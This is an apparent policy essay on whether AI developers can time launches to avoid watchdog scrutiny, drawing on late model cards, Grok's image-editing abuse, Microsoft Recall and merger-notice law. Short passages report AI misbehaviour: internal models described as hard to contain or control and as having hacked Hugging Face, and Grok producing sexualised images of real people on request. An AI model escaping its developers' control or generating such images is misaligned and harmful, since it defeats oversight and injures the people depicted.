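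Suppose every journalist, campaign group and outside researcher ignored AI for a month. Developers would still publish frameworks and launch reports, but nobody outside the companies would compare the two. Officials could read these documents, though no American law requires officials to do so on launch day. Having to write a report might still improve safety a little, since staff may notice a missing test when they have to describe it. The channel for members of the public to report incidents would receive no reports.

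Incident reports to officials would continue, because the duty to file them doesn't depend on a complaint. But the developer has to notice the incident, decide that it meets the definition and report it truthfully. A developer that hides an incident risks a fine only if someone finds out, and without watchdogs that would probably be an employee. The summaries of risk from internal use have the same limitation, though officials at least learn from them about models that no outsider could have examined.

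Whistleblower channels would also keep working, and may be the best protection against a company that conceals something. An employee who knows that a safeguard is missing can report it however busy the news is. SB 53 requires large developers to let such employees report anonymously inside the company, to update them monthly and to pass their reports to directors quarterly. Its special protections cover only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who learns of the problem has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

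An election or a sports final wouldn't distract an auditor, because a company pays the auditor to look. But audits are slow compared with launches. If a developer receives its audit report on 1 March each year, the first report to cover a model launched on 2 March may come a year later, and the public could wait until the end of that month to read a redacted version. By then a newer model may have replaced it. Annual audits are better at finding a company that habitually skips its own safety steps than at catching one bad launch. And if a company follows a weak framework, the auditor will still have to report that it complied.

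In the EU, the AI Office could still test models and demand documents during the month without watchdogs, if it had enough staff and chose to. In California, most of the information officials would still receive is confidential. SB 53 exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and employees' reports from the state's public records law, partly because publishing them could endanger public safety. If the emergency office received an alarming report and did nothing, outsiders might see only an entry in its yearly summary, which will not name the company.

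## How much can watchdogs notice and handle?

Watchdogs can miss a launch even in a week with no election, holiday or sports final if other AI companies are also launching something. They may also lack the people or documents they need to examine it. If a developer uses a model only internally, watchdogs have nothing to examine.

### Several launches at once

The closest evidence on crowding comes from company earnings. In *Driven to Distraction*, Hirshleifer, Lim and Teoh (2009) found that investors respond less to one company's earnings when many others report on the same day. Their 2007 working-paper version gives figures for US companies from 1995 to 2004. In it, they measured how far the share prices of companies with the best and worst earnings surprises moved apart, as DellaVigna and Pollet did for Fridays.

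| Period after the announcement | Least crowded days | Most crowded days |
|---|---|---|
| First two days | 7.07% | 5.67% |
| Next 60 trading days | 2.81% | 7.41% |

On crowded days, investors responded less at first and more later. After adjusting for company size, the day of the week and other differences, the first response was about 20% weaker on the most crowded days than on the least crowded. The two columns total 9.9% and 13.1%, but they would be equal if crowding only delayed the response. Companies that report on the most crowded days tend to be larger, so part of the gap may come from differences between the companies, and part may be chance.

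The effect was larger for good news than for bad. A developer that hides a controversial product among its rivals' launches may therefore reduce the praise it gets more than the criticism.

News from unrelated industries also distracted investors more than news from the same industry. Hirshleifer and colleagues suggest that one entertainment company's record profits might draw attention to other entertainment companies. Similarly, a reporter comparing three new AI models may add a fourth that would otherwise have gone unmentioned. But testing a model takes far more work than mentioning it, and in the psychology experiments that Hirshleifer and colleagues review, people did much worse at two tasks at once when the tasks were similar. Rival launches may therefore interfere much more with testing a product than with noticing it.

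AI launches have become much more frequent. Segreto, in *The Release Clock*, counts 8 flagship releases by seven developers in 2023 (from March onwards), 12 in 2024, 24 in 2025, and 23 in the first half of 2026. Much of the acceleration may be over. The investor Tunguz finds no upward trend in major developers' releases in data starting in November 2025. Monthly numbers still vary a lot. LM Market Cap's *Model Release Velocity*, which includes small models, lists 13 releases in May 2026, 59 in September and 34 in October. All these counts leave out optional features such as face recognition in smart glasses.

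Launches also come in bunches. *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, counts 14 flagship models from Anthropic and OpenAI between 1 January and 22 September 2026, and at least 28 from ten Chinese companies, or about one every six days overall. If 42 launches fell at random over those 265 days, about one week would contain four or more. But four Chinese companies launched flagships in the week before the Spring Festival, and four more did so between 20 and 24 April. Some busy stretches will always turn up in hindsight, but chance would not usually produce two from the Chinese companies alone.

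In the first week of September, Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI all released models within three days. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the pace had picked up partly because everyone was back from their summer holidays, according to IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026), which relays a CNBC report.

On 22 September, Anthropic and OpenAI released models within hours of each other. *What AI slowdown?* (Forlini and Nolan, 2026) covered both launches in one article, mostly about prices. On safety, it relayed Anthropic's statements that its model had undergone the company's most rigorous alignment testing to date and that outside groups had evaluated it. Reporters can't reasonably be expected to check such statements within hours, but within a week both companies had released more models.

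That same week, the newsletter issue *Last Week in AI #345* (2026) led with the five new models. Its headline also mentioned nine incidents of misaligned behaviour that OpenAI had disclosed, so the launches didn't hide the incidents, though the two competed for attention.

### More launches than analysts

Suppose a watchdog group has three analysts who each need ten working days to review a controversial launch properly. A month has about 20 working days, so each analyst finishes two reviews and the group finishes six. If developers make nine controversial launches a month, at least three go unexamined.

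The group could queue the extra launches instead of skipping them. The queue would grow by three a month, reaching 18 launches, or three months' work, after half a year. If a review starts three months after a launch, the developer may have already replaced the model.

Even a group with enough analysts for an average month will fall behind if launches come in bunches. Suppose a group can review six controversial launches a month, and a review is useful only in the month of the launch. If developers make three launches one month and nine the next, the group will use half its capacity in the first month and miss three launches in the second. A quarter of the launches will go unexamined, even though the monthly average is six.

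Watchdogs can reduce this problem by choosing carefully which launches to review in full. If an analyst spends half a day on a first look at each of nine launches, that takes four and a half of the group's 60 working days and still leaves time for five full reviews. The four launches without a full review would be the ones that looked least worrying. Professional investors face the same choice in a busy earnings season. The UCLA Anderson Review notes that they have to decide which company to cover first and so neglect others.

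A first look mostly means reading what the developer has published, so it works badly if the safety report is missing. It also works badly if every group picks the same launches. Two groups of three analysts could review all nine launches between them, but if both choose the six most famous products, the same three still go unexamined. Those three are likely to include optional features in existing products.

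Small groups are also fragile. This one would finish four reviews a month instead of six if it lost an analyst, either because a donor withdrew or because someone had to spend months answering a developer's lawyers. Five of the nine launches would then go unexamined.

AI could help the watchdogs too. If AI tools halved the time a review takes, three analysts could finish twelve a month and keep up easily. But developers have the same tools and more money to spend on them. 新智元 links the faster pace of releases to Anthropic's estimate that its model led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

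### Late safety reports

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in late March 2025 without a model card. On 2 April a spokesperson for Google DeepMind, the company's AI division, said that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Fortune (2025) reported that the card was still missing a week later.

Google published six pages of documentation on 16 April. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called it "meager" and its lateness worrisome. Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had broken its safety commitments was "inaccurate", and that a detailed technical report would follow with the final version of the model.

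The first version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) also promised separate reports on tests for dangerous capabilities, "including one coming soon". By 9 May, Google had removed that promise from the passage. The company may have decided to put those results in the longer report, which appeared in late June. A watchdog waiting for the separate report would have had to notice the missing sentence to learn of the change.

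xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, also without a safety report. The company didn't answer questions about whether one existed, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said that it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but gave no results.

xAI published the results in its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), dated 20 August, six weeks after the launch. On a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, Grok 4 scored between 60% and 71%, depending on the version, compared with 22% for human experts. xAI called biology its area of highest concern and said it had added filters to block dangerous requests.

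The delay also made the model card less informative. It describes the versions of Grok 4 that customers were using in August, after xAI had changed the model's instructions in response to problems in July, so readers can't tell from it which safeguards were working on launch day.

| Document | Users got the model | Report appeared | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, six-page card | Late March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | About 3 weeks |
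| Gemini 2.5 Pro, longer report | Late March 2025 | Late June 2025 | About 3 months |
| Grok 4, model card | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 6 weeks |

Like Google and xAI, OpenAI was late. It published the system card for Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, weeks after releasing the tool in early 2025. Each company could say that it tested before release and needed more time to write up the results. That may well be true, but outsiders can't check it until they see the results.

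Practice in 2026 has been mixed, despite California's same-day rule. OpenAI published its report on GPT-5.3-Codex with the model. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), dated 7 April, mentions that the model is already available to the public but does not give the release date. According to Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*, xAI launched Grok 4.5 without a model card in July, on the same day that OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available. xAI has now published a *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, so if Park is right about launch day, the card was late.

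A report can also change after watchdogs have read it. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) is dated 12 August, and five days later the company corrected some of its results, including those on self-harm and honesty. Correcting errors openly, with a list of changes, is good practice, but an analyst who had used the first version to choose which launches to review would have relied on the wrong numbers.

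### Previews and gradual rollouts

Whether a report is late depends on what counts as the launch. Google called the model it released in March 2025 a preview, and said it would publish the technical report after the final version became generally available. Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.5 Pro* page dates general availability to 17 June, which would make the longer report less than two weeks late, but Fortune (2025) said it arrived months after the full version came out.

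A preview label can honestly warn users that a model may change, and a developer can learn from their complaints before writing a final report. But people could already use Gemini 2.5 Pro for good or ill in March, and Google's model card described it as the company's most advanced model for complex tasks. If a developer uses the label to postpone the full report, the public can use the model for three months before watchdogs see the details. By then the model is no longer news, so reporters have less reason to read the report closely.

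Gradual rollouts, in which a developer gives a feature to a small share of users first, make problems harder for outsiders to spot. Suppose a feature seriously harms one user in 100,000. If all 50 million users get it at once, it harms 500 people, and somebody will probably notice the pattern. If 1% of users get it in the first month, it harms five, and their complaints may look unconnected. Reporters who want to test the feature may not have it yet.

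The same arithmetic is the best argument for gradual rollouts, because a developer that finds the problem in the first month can prevent the other 495 cases. But the developer has to look for the first five, since outsiders are unlikely to find them.

### Models that never launch

Developers also use models they haven't released. Anthropic and OpenAI have internal models far more powerful than their public ones, according to the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which is based on more than two dozen sources. Those sources said the models were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely, and some thought training of new models should stop entirely.

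Before a model is released, reporters have no launch to cover and outside testers can't examine it. Such models can still harm outsiders, as when unreleased models hacked Hugging Face.

The companies are also debating whether to stop releasing their strongest models and use them only internally. This could be a sign of caution, since critics who think a model is dangerous would presumably rather millions of people didn't have it. But an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility covers how it uses models itself. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

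Some people see a compromise in which companies keep their strongest models internal and give customers access through specialised products for science, mathematics or business. Watchdogs could examine those products, but they might have no way to test what the underlying model can do without restrictions.

Closer scrutiny of launches could encourage developers to keep more models internal. If a launch exposes a developer to critics, lawsuits and paperwork, while internal use requires only a confidential summary to a state office, the developer has one more reason not to release a model. The company can still use the unreleased model to write code, do research and build the next one.

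### Why quiet launches get noticed anyway

Outsiders found a problem with Grok 4 within about a day, without any safety report. The software developer Willison (2025) described the model in *Grok 4* on 10 July 2025, the morning after its release. He soon added that it sometimes searched for Elon Musk's posts when asked about controversial topics. Musk's company, xAI, confirmed the behaviour and changed the model's instructions. Willison is one person with a blog, so counting only the staff of watchdog groups understates how many people examine a famous product.

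Competitors watch each other too. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, publicly called xAI's failure to publish a report "reckless". His employer competes with xAI, which is a reason to check what he said, but researchers at rival companies know what a good test looks like, and their salaries don't depend on donations.

Reporters also compete to find stories that others have missed. WIRED found the face recognition code in Meta's app by inspecting software that anyone could download. Employees' leaks to Axios revealed the debate over internal models, which no outsider could have found by testing a product.

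Leaving something out can itself attract attention. When xAI presented Grok 4, it didn't mention that an earlier version had praised Hitler the day before, an omission that Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025) pointed out. Google's missing model card led to several critical articles in April. In late August, five months after the release, British lawmakers accused the company of a breach of trust over the delay, Fortune reported. A dull six-page model card published on launch day would probably have attracted much less attention.

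But the criticism didn't force quick disclosure. xAI published the Grok 4 card five weeks after Nolan's article. Google published its first card a week after Fortune's article on the delay, but it had already promised one, so the article may have made no difference.

How quickly a problem is noticed also depends on what kind it is. Anyone who asked Grok 4 about politics could see it looking up Musk's opinions. Finding out that it beat human experts at troubleshooting virology experiments required a specialised test and people who could interpret the result, and the public had to wait six weeks for xAI to publish its own results.

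## If attention comes late, can a launch still be undone?

Finding a problem six weeks late does little harm if the company can then fix it and nobody has suffered in the meantime. A developer that launched while its critics were busy would then gain only a short delay, much as a share price seems to catch up after investors overlook a Friday earnings report. But some AI features can do permanent damage within days. Grok's image editing and Microsoft's Recall, which records what is on a computer's screen, show how much the harm from a delay can vary.

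### Grok's image editing

In late December 2025, xAI's social network X added a button that let anyone alter any picture on the site by typing what to change. PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025) reported that X didn't notify people when others edited their pictures, or let them opt out. Users could also reply to a post and ask Grok's public account for an edit, which Grok then posted in the same thread.

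This made abuse much easier. According to *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026), anyone who wanted to make and spread a fake sexual image used to have to find a tool, get a photo of the victim, generate the image in private and then post it somewhere. On X, they could do all four with a single public reply.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24 December 2025 | Users complain about the new button |
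| 25 December | Elon Musk promotes it, and the first critical coverage appears |
| 31 December | Musk posts a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and requests surge |
| 3 January 2026 | International media report sexualised edits of women and children |
| 5 January | The UK media regulator, Ofcom, contacts X |
| 8 or 9 January | X limits Grok's image generation to paying subscribers |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation |
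| 14 January | X says it has blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing |
| 26 January | The European Commission opens a formal investigation |

Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, analysed 525,000 of them for the New York Times. One AI model picked out the images that contained women, another classified those as sexual or not, and the reporters checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that 41% of all the images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

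The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok made from 29 December to 8 January. With the help of AI, it classed 12,995 of the sampled images as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That scales up to about 3 million sexualised images in total. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, which scales up to about 23,000.

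Neither total is a count of victims. CCDH counted pictures of people in swimwear as sexualised. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out that CCDH also ignored the users' prompts, so its estimate mixes edits of real photos with pictures of invented people. The figure for children is based on only 101 images, so sampling error alone means the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

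Other counts suggest that the Times estimate is about the right scale. Bouchaud (2026) found in *Grok Unleashed* that 53% of 20,000 Grok images posted between 25 December and 1 January showed people in minimal clothing. During one day in early January, the researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 sexualised images an hour, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). That is about 160,000 a day, compared with the Times average of 200,000.

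At the rate the Times reported, X could have prevented up to 800,000 sexualised images of women by imposing its first limit four days earlier.

### Did the holiday date matter?

There is no evidence that xAI chose the Christmas holidays to avoid attention, and Musk's behaviour suggests the opposite. He advertised the feature on Christmas Day, and his bikini picture set off the surge. On 6 January X's head of product announced that the site had just had its highest engagement ever, though he didn't mention the images. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a Le Monde report that French prosecutors suspect Musk of encouraging the controversy to raise X's value.

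Critics also noticed the feature quickly. PiunikaWeb (2025) covered the backlash on Christmas Day. Many of the early complaints came from artists who didn't want others altering their work, but one user warned on 24 December that anyone could now edit a stranger's family photo.

The holidays may still have slowed the official response. Ofcom contacted X on the first Monday of the year. But that was only five days after the surge began and two days after the German broadcaster DW reported on it in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026), so Ofcom might have taken as long at another time of year.

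### What the pressure changed

X's first limit sharply reduced the number of images, but paying subscribers could still make them. Fortune (2026) noted that the company could at least identify those users more easily. Governments kept up the pressure. Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to block Grok, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*, and California's attorney general opened an investigation.

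X then announced the second limit, which covered paying subscribers too. It also said it would stop users from generating images of people in bikinis or underwear in places where that is illegal, according to The Star's *Musk's Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash* (2026). But on 22 January, Conger and colleagues reported that Grok's own app and website still let people make sexual images in private.

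Abuse on X continued at a lower level. Fontana and colleagues examined about 50,000 image conversations from 19 February to 27 March. In 1,526 of them, or 3%, a user explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok complied, though the researchers couldn't verify whether that person had consented. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 41% and 65% from January, because CCDH and the Times used broader definitions. But the difference is so large that definitions probably don't explain all of it.

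Users also found ways around the ban on bikinis. Only about 5% of the abusive conversations involved swimwear, while in 54% users put the person in some other sexualised outfit. Nine accounts made a fifth of the abusive requests, so X could have prevented many of them by suspending those accounts, although their owners could then have opened new ones.

Formal enforcement has been far slower than public pressure. Ofcom can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue and ask a court to block the site, but by mid-October it had not issued even a provisional finding, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). The European Commission's case was also undecided in early December. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports to the EU had assessed Grok. An EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect on 2 December, almost a year after the launch.

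X therefore changed Grok before any of these investigations had produced a decision. If it had waited for the criticism to pass, the British and European investigations would not yet have forced it to do anything.

### Microsoft's Recall

Microsoft announced Recall in May 2024 for a new line of Windows computers. The feature would regularly save screenshots so users could search for anything they had seen. Microsoft planned to make a preview widely available on 18 June, which gave critics about four weeks to examine the idea before ordinary users were at risk.

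The security researcher Kevin Beaumont warned that an attacker could steal a person's whole history of computer use with a few lines of code, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Reverses Windows Recall* (2024). Microsoft responded in early June by making Recall opt-in and adding protections against turning it on by accident. On 13 June, five days before the planned release, it postponed the wide preview and said volunteers who test early versions of Windows would get Recall first. Microsoft released it more widely in April 2025, about ten months late.

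Microsoft's *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024) presented the postponement as a way to use its testers' expertise and meet the company's security standards. That may be true, but Microsoft was going to skip that round of testing until critics objected.

Suppose Microsoft had announced and released Recall on the same day, and Beaumont had needed the same few weeks to raise his objection. By then, Recall would have saved weeks of some users' emails, bank pages and private messages on their computers. Microsoft could still have switched Recall off, but it couldn't have retrieved anything a thief had already copied.

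Recall is a favourable example, though. It was a prominent feature from one of the world's largest software companies, so many security researchers had a reason to examine it. Four weeks might make no difference for an obscure feature that nobody examines.

### The feature that stayed

Critics didn't get rid of either product. Microsoft released a safer version of Recall, and X kept Grok's image editing but added two limits in January in response to criticism. The original complaint about Grok was that anyone could alter a stranger's picture without asking, and neither limit required the stranger's consent.

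X had obvious reasons to keep the image-editing feature. It brought the site a lot of traffic and had harmless uses, such as changing a background. The sexual images may have helped the feature survive, because they made the artists' complaint look minor by comparison. Once X had banned bikini edits, it could say it had dealt with the scandal.

The abuse may still cost the company a lot. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, estimated the legal risks linked to Grok at more than €460 million before its stock market listing. Liability on that scale might make another developer more careful, but it doesn't remove images that are already on the internet.

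### What makes a launch hard to undo

The longer a feature is available, the more people build it into their work or daily lives. When OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model in ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users objected that the company restored it for paying customers within days. A developer that withdraws a popular feature for safety reasons can expect similar complaints from its customers, while the people the feature harms may not be customers.

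Rivals may also have copied the feature by the time its critics are heard. Suppose a company with half the market withdraws a harmful feature, and four in five of its users move to a competitor's version. Total use falls by only 10%, so the company has lost most of those users and prevented little harm. That gives it a good argument for keeping the feature. Meta made a similar point about face recognition when it said comparable products were already on the market.

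Withdrawing a feature also doesn't delete what it has collected or produced. A company can delete data on its own servers, as Facebook said it would do with more than a billion faceprints, but outsiders usually can't verify that it has. It can't delete copies that other people have saved. Many Grok images stayed up even where xAI or X could have removed them. On 2 January, Bouchaud found most of the sampled content still on X, although Grok's account had publicly acknowledged the abuse. Five months later, dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician were still on Grok's website, according to a WIRED investigation reported by Clubic.

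Victims often have to find such images themselves. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) criticize the EU's rules for applying only after the harm and depending on victims to report it. Reporting doesn't always get the images removed. Fontana and colleagues cite an experiment on X in which reports of non-consensual sexual images led to no removals in three weeks, while copyright complaints about such images led to quick removals.

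Search results can continue to harm a politician after a fake image has been removed. Shultz and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 of them, 46 of whom were women, to deepfake pornography. Eight had fake images online at the time. For 37, search engines still listed pages whose content might have been deleted or might never have existed.

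A launch is hardest to undo when the developer publishes the model's weights. X could restrict Grok for everyone at once because the model runs on the company's servers. But anyone can copy published weights and run the model on their own computer. The developer can take down the original file, but it can't recall the copies or force their owners to install a safeguard. If critics find a serious problem even a day after the release, it may be too late to withdraw the model.

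Published weights also help watchdogs, who can test the model without the developer's permission and keep testing the same version for years. Fontana and colleagues used a downloadable model, Qwen3.5, to find the abusive images on X. Whether that benefit outweighs the risk depends on whether the model could do enough harm to need recalling, for example by helping people make a biological weapon.

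### When late attention is enough

The harm from a delay in scrutiny depends on how many people the product harms each day, how long the delay lasts and how much of the harm is permanent. Suppose two features each harm 100 people a day, and an election delays criticism of both by three weeks. Each feature harms 2,100 more people in that time. If one feature overcharges people, the company can refund them, but if the other leaks their medical records, nobody can make those records private again.

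| Launch | Who was exposed before the change? | Could the company switch it off? | What could it not undo? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | No ordinary users | Yes | Nothing known |
| Grok's image editing | Anyone with a picture on X | Yes | Images that others had saved or reposted |
| A model with downloadable weights | Anyone its users could harm | No | Every copy, and any harm done with it |

Late attention is good enough in cases like Recall and Meta's face recognition software. Meta removed nearly all of the code before any user could turn the feature on. Late attention is also good enough for many chatbot faults, such as Grok 4 looking up Musk's opinions, which xAI could correct by changing the model's instructions.

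The most worrying launches are those whose harm is fast, permanent and hidden. If thieves were quietly copying people's screen histories, for example, they could do great damage during a week when the experts were busy, before anyone objected. Speed alone doesn't make strategic timing dangerous, because fast harm is often easy to see. Grok posted its images in public, so researchers could count them within days. If people had made them only in Grok's app, outsiders would have had to wait for victims to come across them.

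Critics have more time when harm is slow, but not as much as it seems. If an AI companion gradually made lonely people lonelier, researchers might need two years to establish this. By then millions of people might depend on the companion, and every rival might sell one. The developer could still switch it off in an afternoon, but would have far more reason not to. The few weeks gained by launching during an election would hardly matter over two years, unless early objections would have stopped the product before people came to rely on it.

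Late attention also achieves nothing unless someone acts on it. Microsoft and X both changed their products under public pressure, but they had other businesses that a scandal could hurt. A small company that sells only an app for undressing people in photos has no other business to protect. Its critics need an official with the power to stop it, and the Grok investigations suggest that using such powers can take a year or more.

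### Launches that nobody noticed

Recall and Grok's image editing are well known because critics noticed them. Any list of such cases leaves out the ones nobody noticed, as with buried data breaches, so it makes late attention look more effective than it is.

Suppose companies make 100 harmful launches. Critics eventually notice 20, and the companies reverse 10 of those. Someone who collects cases from the news will find only the 20 and conclude that half of all harmful launches are reversed, when the true share is one in ten.

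Some bias also runs in the other direction, because a company may quietly drop a feature after a private complaint or a staff warning without outsiders ever hearing of it. If companies did this with 15 of the 80 unnoticed launches, the true share would be 25%, still only half of what the news suggests. Developers' release notes and old app versions could reveal some of these reversals, but they wouldn't show which of the remaining features had harmed anyone.

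## Would a mandatory notice period help?

If developers had to announce launches a month ahead, critics could spot some harmful ones before anyone got hurt. Developers would still choose when to file their notices, but critics could read them at any time during that month.

Suppose developers have to post every planned launch on a public register. On a normal day, there is a 5% chance that a critic picks up a particular filing. On a busy day, the chance is 2%. If each day brings a fresh chance that doesn't depend on the days before, the chance that somebody picks up the filing before launch is

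1 − 0.95ⁿ × 0.98ᵇ

where *n* is the number of normal days in the notice period and *b* the number of busy ones.

| Notice period | Chance that a critic picks up the filing |
|---|---|
| 1 busy day | 2% |
| 10 busy days | 18% |
| 30 busy days | 45% |
| 10 busy days and 20 normal days | 71% |
| 30 normal days | 79% |

If a filing is open for only one day, choosing a busy day more than halves the chance that critics notice it. If it is open for thirty days, a ten-day distraction lowers that chance only from 79% to 71%. That reduction is still useful to developers, so some would start timing their filings instead of their launches, but critics would notice most of those filings anyway.

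A critic who spots a filing on the last day has too little time to review it. If a proper review takes two weeks, the critic has to spot the filing within the first 16 days. The chance of that is 56% if the ten busy days come at the end of the notice period, and 40% if they come at the start. A developer that wanted to exploit a ten-day sports tournament would therefore do best to file on the day the tournament opens.

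These figures are probably too high, because days are not independent. A group that is too short of staff to read the register on Monday is probably still short of staff on Friday. Suppose that in half of all cases, the only group able to understand the filing has no staff free to read it all month, and in the other half it has a 4% chance of noticing it on each busy day. The average daily chance is still 2%, but the chance over thirty busy days falls from 45% to 35%.

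A short notice period would also end before a long distraction does. If every day is busy, it takes about 61 days to reach the 71% that a mostly normal month provides. An election season can easily last that long, and the "dynamic political environment" in Meta's memo had no obvious end.

### Mergers

Until the late 1970s, American companies could merge without telling the government first. Wollmann's *How to Get Away with Merger* describes "midnight mergers", in which rivals combined quietly, hoping their operations would be too entangled to separate by the time anyone found out. Officials relied on the press to find these deals. Senator Philip Hart complained in 1975 that if the *Wall Street Journal* missed a merger, the authorities might miss it too.

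Undoing a merger was slow even when officials found out about it. After El Paso Natural Gas bought its only potential rival in one market, the government's challenge lasted 17 years and went to the Supreme Court seven times (Stapp, 2019, *New Paper Reveals "Stealth" Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*).

Congress responded with the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976. Companies planning a large enough deal must notify the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), then usually wait 30 days. The agencies can extend the wait by demanding more documents and can ask a court to block the deal.

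Companies reported 2,006 deals to the FTC and DOJ in the year to September 2025, according to the agencies' *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025*. The agencies demanded more documents for about 2% of them. They took action against 18 deals that year, 16 of which companies had reported. Reported deals make up only 15% to 20% of all US deals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Developments in Hart-Scott-Rodino Merger Review* (2026). The agencies therefore acted against roughly one reported deal in 125, but at most about one unreported deal in 4,000. This is partly because reported deals tend to be bigger, and bigger deals are more likely to raise antitrust concerns.

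A 2001 change in the law allowed a fairer comparison. Congress raised the size at which companies had to report a deal from $15 million to $50 million. Wollmann (2019) found in *Stealth Consolidation* that, among deals that no longer needed a notice, investigations fell almost to zero and mergers between competitors rose sharply. The American Economic Association's *Stealth consolidation under weakened antitrust laws* (2019) shows that mergers between companies in different industries did not rise in the same way. Officials are more likely to challenge mergers between competitors, so this difference makes sense if the notice rule had been deterring mergers they might have challenged.

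Stapp accepts that the change led to more mergers but not that these were harmful. The study counted companies as competitors if they belonged to the same broad industry, but two funeral homes may serve different cities. The authorities also blocked very few mergers, about 13 a year before the change and 9 a year after, so the numbers can't show whether more illegal deals got through.

Wollmann's later work on kidney dialysis answers much of this objection, because dialysis patients need treatment several times a week and have to use a nearby clinic. About 4,000 clinics changed owners between 1996 and 2017, and the companies had to report only about half of these changes. When a reported takeover would have left a local market highly concentrated, the authorities made the buyer sell clinics in up to about 90% of cases. They almost never stepped in when an unreported takeover left a market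 that concentrated, even if it created a local monopoly.

Unreported takeovers that greatly reduced local competition harmed patients. Survival rates fell by 2 percentage points from a base of 86%, and hospitalisation rates rose by 4 points from a base of 64%. Wollmann estimates that requiring notice of every dialysis merger would have brought benefits of about $2.1 billion and cost the government $10 million. The estimate relies on a model of how companies would have behaved and excludes their filing costs.

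Those costs can matter. In February 2026 a federal court struck down a longer merger notification form that would have cost companies an estimated $139 million a year. The FTC couldn't name one illegal merger in 46 years that the old form had missed and the longer one would have stopped. The agency has appealed. The ruling leaves the case for notice itself intact, but it suggests that a short form may provide most of the benefit.

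Mergers are good evidence only for confidential notice to officials. The authorities generally can't publish the filings, so watchdogs don't see them. The system works because officials have the job of reading every filing and can then go to court. It replaced oversight that depended on reports in the *Wall Street Journal*.

Some evidence suggests that public disclosure matters too. *A New Era of Midnight Mergers* (Barrios and Wollmann, 2022) uses the thresholds above which companies must tell investors about a deal, and finds that telling investors increased the risk of antitrust trouble. It also estimates that companies carried out $2.3 trillion of undisclosed mergers between 2002 and 2016.

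### Police surveillance

Several American cities require public notice before their police buy surveillance technology. By February 2020, 15 places had passed such laws, according to *New CCOPS on the Beat*, a report by the campaign group S.T.O.P. San Francisco's law, passed in 2019, covers most city departments. A department that wants new surveillance technology must publish a report on its likely effects and a proposed policy for its use. At least 30 days later, the elected Board of Supervisors decides whether to approve the policy.

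*The City Should Consider Risk-Based Monitoring of Surveillance Technology* (2025), an audit by the San Francisco Controller's Office, reports that the city had approved 53 surveillance technology policies by August 2024. But 31 technologies that departments already had in 2019 still lacked one, and 22 of these belonged to the police. The law let departments keep using old technology until the supervisors reached a decision, so they lost nothing by being slow. Under merger law, by contrast, a company can't complete its deal until it has filed and waited.

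Most departments in the auditors' sample skipped some of the required steps, such as posting documents on their own websites on time. This did little harm, because the proposals still appeared on the supervisors' website. One full-time employee administered the law, and nobody was assigned to check that departments obeyed it. The employee had to put a device that counts park visitors through the same process as a drone capable of face recognition.

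The exceptions grew over time. The district attorney and the sheriff exempted 48 technologies between them by writing letters. In 2024 voters allowed the police to try new technology for a year before proposing a policy, and to keep using it until the supervisors decided. In an emergency, any department can use unapproved technology for up to seven days if it reports to the supervisors within 60 days. The auditors found six such reports, all from the police, and two were late.

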